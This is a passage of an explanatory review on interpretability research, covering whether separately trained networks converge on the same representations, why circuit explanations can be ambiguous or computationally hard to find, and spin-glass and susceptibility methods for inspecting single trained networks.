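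*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and pizza algorithms are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 uniquely identify any number from 0 to 14. To add 7 and 12 modulo 15, one can therefore add their remainders separately, which gives 1 modulo 3 and 4 modulo 5, and then find the only number from 0 to 14 with those remainders, which is 4.

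A prime modulus p can't be split up exactly like this. But a neuron with frequency k is active on bands of numbers spaced roughly p/k apart, and these bands approximate a set of numbers that share a remainder. The paper calls this an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and together they leave one. If every frequency rules out a fixed share of the wrong answers, the number of frequencies needed grows only as the logarithm of p, as in the abstract algorithm. The paper reports that this description fits all the architectures tested.

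How useful this unification is depends on how much the abstract description still predicts. The coset description predicts what individual neurons respond to and roughly how many frequencies a network needs. That makes it more informative than "the network computes a + b modulo p", which also fits every successful network but doesn't describe how the network works internally. The coset description doesn't predict which frequencies a particular network uses, or whether it multiplies or adds positions. Modular addition is also an unusually favourable case because its mathematical structure allows few good methods, while predicting text may allow many more.

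### Do large models converge?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one model is trained on images and another on text. This idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, covers models that differ by much more than their starting weights.

For their main measurement, Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 pictures to an image model and the pictures' captions to a language model. For each picture, they listed the ten others that the image model represented most similarly, and they did the same for its caption in the language model. The score is the average percentage of entries that the two lists share. Unrelated models would score about 1%. They found that more capable language models scored higher.

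In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) examined whether model size alone could produce such a trend. Many other similarity measures give wider models higher scores even if their activations are unrelated, and taking the best match over all pairs of layers favours deeper models. They corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions many times, repeating the whole measurement after each shuffle, and subtracting the part of the score that chance could explain.

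Across 204 pairs of models, the correction greatly weakened the trend for measures that compare all distances at once. For one of these measures, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, point out that this comparison changed two things, since the neighbour measure is local and ignores distances. They added a global measure that also ignores distances. For each model, it connects all the inputs into the tree with the shortest total length, then counts how many links two models' trees share. This overlap also increased with capability after correction. The trend weakened when they required the lengths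 of shared links or neighbour distances to agree as well. On their account, models converge on which inputs are related, both nearby and across the whole data set.

But the agreement may extend only to broad categories. With only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbours of a photograph of a car may be the few other vehicles. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million, which made the ten nearest neighbours much closer matches. The overlap between image and language models fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. The nearest neighbours in an image model might now be cars photographed from the same angle, while those in a language model might be captions about the same make of car. The overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, which also suggests agreement on broad categories.

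Koepke and colleagues also found that the upward trend levels off for recent language models. But pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept their agreement as the collection grew. Two training runs are more like these pairs, which suggests that the runs could agree in much finer detail than an image model and a language model do.

None of these measures identifies individual features. Two models could both represent French texts as close together, one because of their vocabulary and the other because of their accented letters. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related philosophical objection, that similarity alone doesn't establish what a representation is about.

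### Which levels repeat

The overall organisation of a small language model seems to repeat across training runs. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) trained four small models from different random starts and mapped how their internal parts respond to different patterns of text. The maps had very similar large-scale shapes, including a separate "fin" for spacing tokens. The fin developed differently, however. Some tokens split off from the main body during training in only two of the models. The researchers examined only one of the four closely, so they don't know why.

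| Level of description | Does it repeat across separately trained networks? |
|---|---|
| Broad grouping of inputs | Yes, partly even between image and language models |
| Abstract algorithm | Yes for modular addition; unknown for most of what language models do |
| Subspaces | Yes in the first two layers of image classifiers; unclear in later layers |
| Version of a circuit and its frequencies | No, they vary between runs |
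| Single neurons | Mostly no; 1–5% in small language models |
| Dictionary features | Some recur, but the autoencoders' own variation hides the true share |

The third step of the glass claim, that different solutions have different features, is therefore true of most neurons and of details such as frequencies, but probably false of broad categories. For language models, the evidence is weakest on dictionary features, where much of the inspection is done.

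## Can one trained network be inspected even if it is one of many solutions?

Researchers may be able to work out what each of two language models has learned even if the models were trained from different starting points and have different features. The fourth step of the glass claim contradicts this. In a crystal, you can predict where the other atoms are from the positions of a few, but in a glass you can predict very little beyond the nearest atoms. Similarly, if a network's weights depend arbitrarily on its starting point, researchers may have to examine every part separately and start over with the next network.

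The reply is that researchers have full access to a trained network and don't have to explain the networks that training might have produced instead. But, as with a complete list of an alloy's spin directions, full access doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. At least three things can still go wrong:

- No short description of the network exists.
- Several descriptions fit it equally well.
- A good description exists, but finding it costs too much.

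A large number of possible solutions doesn't imply any of these. The modular addition network uses five of 56 possible frequencies. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose those five, but recording which ones the network uses takes only 22 bits.

### When no short description exists

Suppose a network has memorised 1,000 labels that came from coin tosses. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of labels and far fewer short descriptions, so fewer than one set in 500 has a description at least ten bits shorter than the list itself. An accurate account of what the network learned is therefore almost always about as long as the list. The same problem arises in a milder form in language models, because no rule predicts the birth years of thousands of people. The difficulty comes from the data and would remain if training had only one possible solution.

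A glassy state could add details to a network that the data don't determine. A description of the network has to be usable as well as short. For example, a symmetric binary perceptron with 10,000 weights and 10,000 patterns has about 2⁴⁴⁹³ solutions, so someone who knows the patterns could number the solutions and identify one with about 4,493 bits instead of 10,000. But nobody could use that number to understand the perceptron, because decoding it would mean searching through the solutions.

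How long a description of a network must be also depends on what people want to predict with it. One sentence about the denoising network's purpose is enough to predict its usual output, but predicting the effect of removing a particular unit may require the full list of connections. A long description can still be easy to use if each entry makes sense on its own, as in a dictionary.

### When several descriptions fit equally well

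Consider a network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that should output 1 if exactly one input is 1. It has four hidden units and outputs 1 whenever A − B + C + D is at least ½:

| Inputs | A: at least one | B: both | C: only the first | D: only the second | A − B + C + D | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
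| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We can look for a circuit by keeping some of the hidden units and setting the others to zero. Six of the sixteen possible selections give the right output for all four inputs. Two of these six, A with B and C with D, stop working if we remove either unit. The first pair suggests that the network checks for "at least one, but not both", and the second that it checks for "only the first, or only the second". Both explanations match the network's output on all four inputs.

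In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed that this happens systematically in networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. They trained the networks on logical functions and tried two common strategies. One finds a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour, then interprets that circuit. The other starts from a possible algorithm and looks for the activity in the network that carries out each step. The researchers test a match by replacing that activity with the corresponding activity from another input and checking whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm.

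Neither strategy gave a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Different algorithms passed the replacement test perfectly, and the same algorithm could match several parts of the network's activity.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Unit A computes "at least one" if we read 1 as true, and "neither" if we read 0 as true. These descriptions are equivalent, so they lead to the same predictions.

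The two circuits in the example differ more seriously, but stricter tests show that each is only part of the mechanism. Suppose the network runs on (1, 0), with the values of A and B replaced by those from (1, 1). If A and B were the whole mechanism, the output would change to 0, but it stays at 1 because C is still active. The same kind of test shows that C and D are incomplete too. The network contains both circuits, and a description of all four units correctly predicts the result of every such experiment, so the two short explanations were incomplete rather than competing.

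Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. One could accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it, which is reasonable if the explanation has passed tests of its intended use. In the example, either pair of units predicts the ordinary outputs, but someone who relied on C and D might think it safe to delete B. Deleting B alone makes the network output 1 for the input (1, 1). Researchers who want a unique explanation can instead use stricter criteria or require an explanation to pass several kinds of test.

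It isn't clear how far the result extends to large networks. A logical function of two inputs allows only four observations, too few to rule out many explanations. A language model allows vastly more observations but also has vastly more candidate explanations. Sparse autoencoders find different dictionaries in the same language model, which suggests that the problem persists in larger networks. In all these cases, the ambiguity is within a single fixed network, so it doesn't depend on how many other solutions training could have reached.

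### When a good description is too costly to find

Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons and ten of them are enough to produce its output on some input. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten neurons. Testing them all at a billion per second would take over eight million years, so a researcher needs a faster way to find ten that are enough.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, examined whether such methods can exist for fully connected networks. They translated common questions about circuits into precise computational problems and proved how hard each one is. Many are NP-hard. If the widely believed conjecture that P ≠ NP is true, no algorithm can solve every case of these problems in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

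| Question about the network's output on one input | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Which small set of neurons produces the same output on its own? | Hard |
| Which small set of neurons changes the output if we remove it? | Hard |
| Which small set changes the output if we fix its activations at a given value? | Hard |
| Which small set, given its activations from another input, reproduces that input's output? | Hard |
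| How many sets of neurons produce the same output on their own? | Hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any few neurons from a chosen group? | Hard in general, manageable for a small group |
| Which set produces the same output and includes at least one neuron it can't do without? | Fast |
| Which neurons respond strongly to one list of inputs and weakly to another? | Fast (needs no single input) |

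Some hard problems become manageable if one part of the problem is small. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) explains this by contrasting two standard problems about networks of points and lines. Suppose a road map has 1,000 junctions. To find ten junctions that together touch every road, we can pick any untouched road and add one of its two ends. Doing this ten times gives at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possibilities. Every known method for finding ten junctions that all have direct roads to one another takes time that rises steeply with the size of the map, with an exponent that grows with the number of junctions we want.

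Finding a small sufficient circuit resembles the harder of these problems. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the search remains intractable even if the circuit is small and the network has few layers, few inputs and outputs, and small weights. They also ruled out efficient approximation algorithms that always find a circuit within a fixed amount or a chosen percentage of the smallest possible size, as well as several kinds that succeed only with high probability.

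A circuit that works on every possible input is even harder to find. We can check a proposed circuit on one input by running it once, but a network that takes 100 on/off values has about 10³⁰ possible inputs, too many to run the circuit on. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this difference in difficulty partly explains why some circuits look convincing on a test set but fail on other inputs.

The fast alternative removes neurons from the full network one at a time until the output changes, without requiring the resulting circuit to be the smallest. The neurons left just before the change still produce the right output, and removing one known neuron from that set changes it. Finding this set takes at most one run per neuron. In the four-unit example, with input (1, 0), we could remove A and B without changing the output, but then removing C would change it. The circuit is therefore C and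 D. But D is inactive on this input, so the circuit includes a unit that contributes nothing.

In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues published an automated method that works in much the same way, cutting components whose removal has little effect. According to Adolfi and colleagues, such methods are well suited to finding circuits with some unnecessary parts, but are unlikely to find the smallest circuits reliably. This would explain several problems researchers have seen in practice, including unnecessary components and results that vary with the settings.

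These theorems concern the worst case over all possible weights, whether or not training got stuck, so they don't show that any particular trained network is hard to inspect. Choosing weights that fit a data set is also NP-hard in general, yet training usually succeeds for large networks. Trained networks may similarly have some regularity that makes their circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues consider this possible but think the experimental evidence so far points the other way. They also note that one can translate the single-input problems into satisfiability, a standard logic problem with solvers that often work well. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues a related goal, automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

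### Treating the neurons as spins

Physicists have tried to inspect single networks with tools from spin-glass theory. *Neural Networks as Spin Models* (Barney, Winer and Galitski, 2024) replaces every neuron with a spin that is +1 or −1 and uses the weight between two neurons as the fixed coupling between their spins, as in Hopfield's memory network. Each spin interacts only with spins in neighbouring layers. The couplings work in both directions, whereas an ordinary network passes signals only forward.

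Before training, the weights are independent random numbers, so the spins form a layered version of the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, a standard spin glass. Barney and colleagues calculated the temperature at which replica symmetry breaks. If every layer has the same width and the weights have variance C divided by that width, then

T_c = √(2C cos(π/(L + 2)))

for a network with L layers of weights. With C = 1 and L = 4, this gives about 1.32. They describe the result as an analytical proof, but it relies on the replica method, whose last step isn't rigorous. The translation from random weights to random couplings is exact by construction.

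Trained weights are no longer independent random numbers, so one can't average over them in the same way. Barney and colleagues instead used the Thouless–Anderson–Palmer (TAP) equations, which describe the average direction of each spin in one particular system. Above the melting temperature, the equations have only one solution, in which every average is zero. Just below it, new solutions appear, and one can tell the kind of transition from how many there are. Near the transition, finding these solutions reduces to calculating the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the couplings.

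They applied this to networks with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, trained on MNIST. One version restricted neurons to ±1, and the other used ordinary ReLU units. Before training, a large group of eigenvalues reached the critical value together, so a great many solutions appeared at once, as in a glass. Training quickly separated a few eigenvalues from the rest. A single solution then appeared first, along with its mirror image, which has every spin reversed.

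Barney and colleagues call this hidden order. To see what that can mean, take a list ξ of random +1s and −1s and set each coupling to

Jᵢₖ = ξᵢξₖ/N

Although the couplings look like a random mixture of positive and negative numbers, every closed loop contains an even number of negative ones, so no loop is frustrated. The two lowest-energy states are ξ and −ξ, and knowing the list lets us treat the system as an ordinary magnet. The trained couplings are less simple, because most of their eigenvalues still look random.

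The result applies only to temperatures near the melting point. Barney and colleagues acknowledge that more solutions could appear at lower temperatures, so training may have removed the glassy transition without removing all glassy behaviour.

### Overlap curves for a single network

Jun Li (2025), in *A Spin Glass Characterization of Neural Networks*, uses the same translation but simulates the spins over a range of temperatures:

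1. Turn the neurons into spins and use the trained weights as couplings.
2. Choose a temperature and create 1,000 replicas, each with its own spin directions.
3. Update the spins repeatedly at random, favouring directions that lower the energy.
4. After 200 rounds, calculate the overlap between every pair of replicas and average the absolute values.
5. Repeat at other temperatures and plot the averages as a curve.

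The average uses absolute values because reversing every spin leaves the energy unchanged, so overlaps of +0.8 and −0.8 are equally likely and would otherwise cancel. In most of Li's networks, which have 768 neurons, unrelated replicas would have an average absolute overlap of about 0.03.

Trained networks had much higher overlaps than untrained ones at low temperature, both in classifying images and in predicting the next character in Shakespeare. In the simple task of telling the digits 0 and 1 apart, the overlap began to rise only after the training loss and test accuracy had levelled off. Accuracy was above 99.9% at step 792, but the overlap curve changed substantially between then and step 3,168. The change wasn't visible in histograms of the weights at the two steps.

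A change to a network's weights can easily be invisible in a histogram of those weights and still matter a great deal. For example, a 256 × 256 matrix of random weights with a standard deviation of 0.0625 has a largest singular value of about 2, which is the most it can amplify a signal. Adding a regular pattern that changes every weight by 0.0156 up or down raises the standard deviation by only 3%. But it more than doubles the largest singular value, to about 4.25, because the small changes to all the weights add up.

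### Do the two results conflict?

Barney and colleagues found that training replaces a glass with order, while Li interprets the rising overlaps as a sign that more metastable states are emerging. Their measurements may still be consistent. If training strengthens one hidden pattern, more replicas will settle close to that pattern or its mirror image, which will raise their average absolute overlap. Barney and colleagues also found that the melting temperature keeps rising, though more slowly, after the error on new images levels off. At a fixed temperature below melting, the spins would then become more firmly ordered and the overlap would keep rising, as in Li's experiment.

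These cases can have the same average overlap. An average of 0.5 could mean that every pair of replicas has an overlap of 0.5, which is compatible with a single state and its mirror image, or that half of the pairs have an overlap of 0.9 and the rest 0.1, which would suggest separate groups. Only the second case looks like replica symmetry breaking. Li acknowledges that the method uses only the average and doesn't measure relaxation times. A more direct test would be to plot the full distribution of overlaps well below the melting temperature for the networks that Barney and colleagues trained.

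Overlap curves may still help detect unusual networks. Li trained part of an image classifier to give a fixed response to a random pattern, then rescaled its weights to match the distribution of ordinary random starting weights. The curve still differed clearly from that of a normal untrained network. After further training with a very small learning rate, the classifier reached about the same accuracy as one trained with a larger rate, but its curve was different and it was more vulnerable to the planted pattern. However, the method can miss a planted pattern. When Li put a visible one in the images themselves, the curve didn't change in the same way, possibly because earlier layers had transformed the pattern.

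Neither method identifies what a feature means, because that depends on what activates it, and both methods use only the weights, without showing the network any pictures or text. For example, exchanging the output neurons for "cat" and "dog", along with all their weights, renumbers the spins but leaves their energies the same, so the melting temperature and overlap curve don't change. Barney and colleagues speculate that the hidden order encodes the classification task. One could test this by checking whether the neurons that point up in the hidden pattern respond to particular digits.

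### Sampling around the trained weights

Another approach from physics connects parts of a network to the data. It again treats the weights as the moving parts, but studies only the neighbourhood of one trained solution. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) explored this neighbourhood with the same noisy gradient descent used to estimate the local learning coefficient.

Baker and colleagues wanted to know how a part of the network would respond if the training data changed slightly, for example if they contained a little more computer code. Physicists call such a response a susceptibility, after the response of a magnet to a weak magnetic field. A standard result makes it possible to calculate the response from the system's natural fluctuations, without changing the data or retraining the network. For a component C and a token y that follows the text x, the susceptibility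 is

χ = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ_xy − L)

Here φ_C is the increase in the overall loss when only the weights of C move, ℓ_xy is the loss on this token, and L is the average loss over all tokens.

For example, suppose three samples of a component's weights raise the overall loss by 0, 0.1 and 0.2. If the loss on a token exceeds the average loss by 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 in those samples, the covariance is positive and χ is about −0.007. Damage to this component hurts the token more than it hurts text in general, so the component probably helps to predict it. If the differences were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, χ would be about +0.007, which suggests that the component works against that prediction. (In practice, the researchers first subtract each component's average, so what matters is how a token compares with others.)

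Researchers tested the method on a two-layer transformer with 3 million weights and 16 attention heads, the components of its attention layers. They calculated the susceptibility of every head to many tokens, then looked for combinations of heads that responded together. The strongest combination accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second, and mainly reflected how the model divides text into words. The next strongest separated the heads of the induction circuit from the rest. This circuit helps the model continue repeated sequences, so that after seeing "Prior Art" once, it expects "Art" after the next "Prior".

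The same division appeared in all four separately trained models. This is good evidence that a physics-based method can find a meaningful circuit in one network without information about other solutions. It is weaker evidence that the method can discover unknown circuits, because earlier experiments had already identified the induction heads. The relevant combination also accounted for only 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, so someone who didn't already know about the induction heads might have overlooked it.

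Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, applied the method more broadly to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights. They calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context and grouped tokens that produced similar responses across the attention heads. To find the groups, they linked each token to its nearest neighbours and looked for sets with many internal links and few links to other tokens. They found 510 interpretable clusters, such as words that start a sentence, the exponent 2 in mathematics, and opening brackets after a function name.

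About half of the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in Pythia-70M, a larger model in the same family, so two quite different methods recovered some of the same structure in different models. The unmatched half is harder to interpret, because the models differ and autoencoders can miss features or find different ones each time they are trained. The clusters also remained coherent in larger models, with up to 1.4 billion weights.

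A cluster groups predictions that depend on the model's components in a similar way. It doesn't fully explain how the model makes those predictions, but researchers can read the cluster's tokens and form a hypothesis about what they have in common, which they can't do with an overlap curve.

Baker and colleagues say their main limitation is the quality of the sampling. A glassy neighbourhood would make the sampling worse. If barriers confined the weights to a small part of the region, the estimate of how the components respond could be precise but misleading. Comparing runs with different lengths and different starting points near the trained weights would help show whether this happens. If the estimates agree, any disorder elsewhere in the loss landscape matters little for this kind of inspection.
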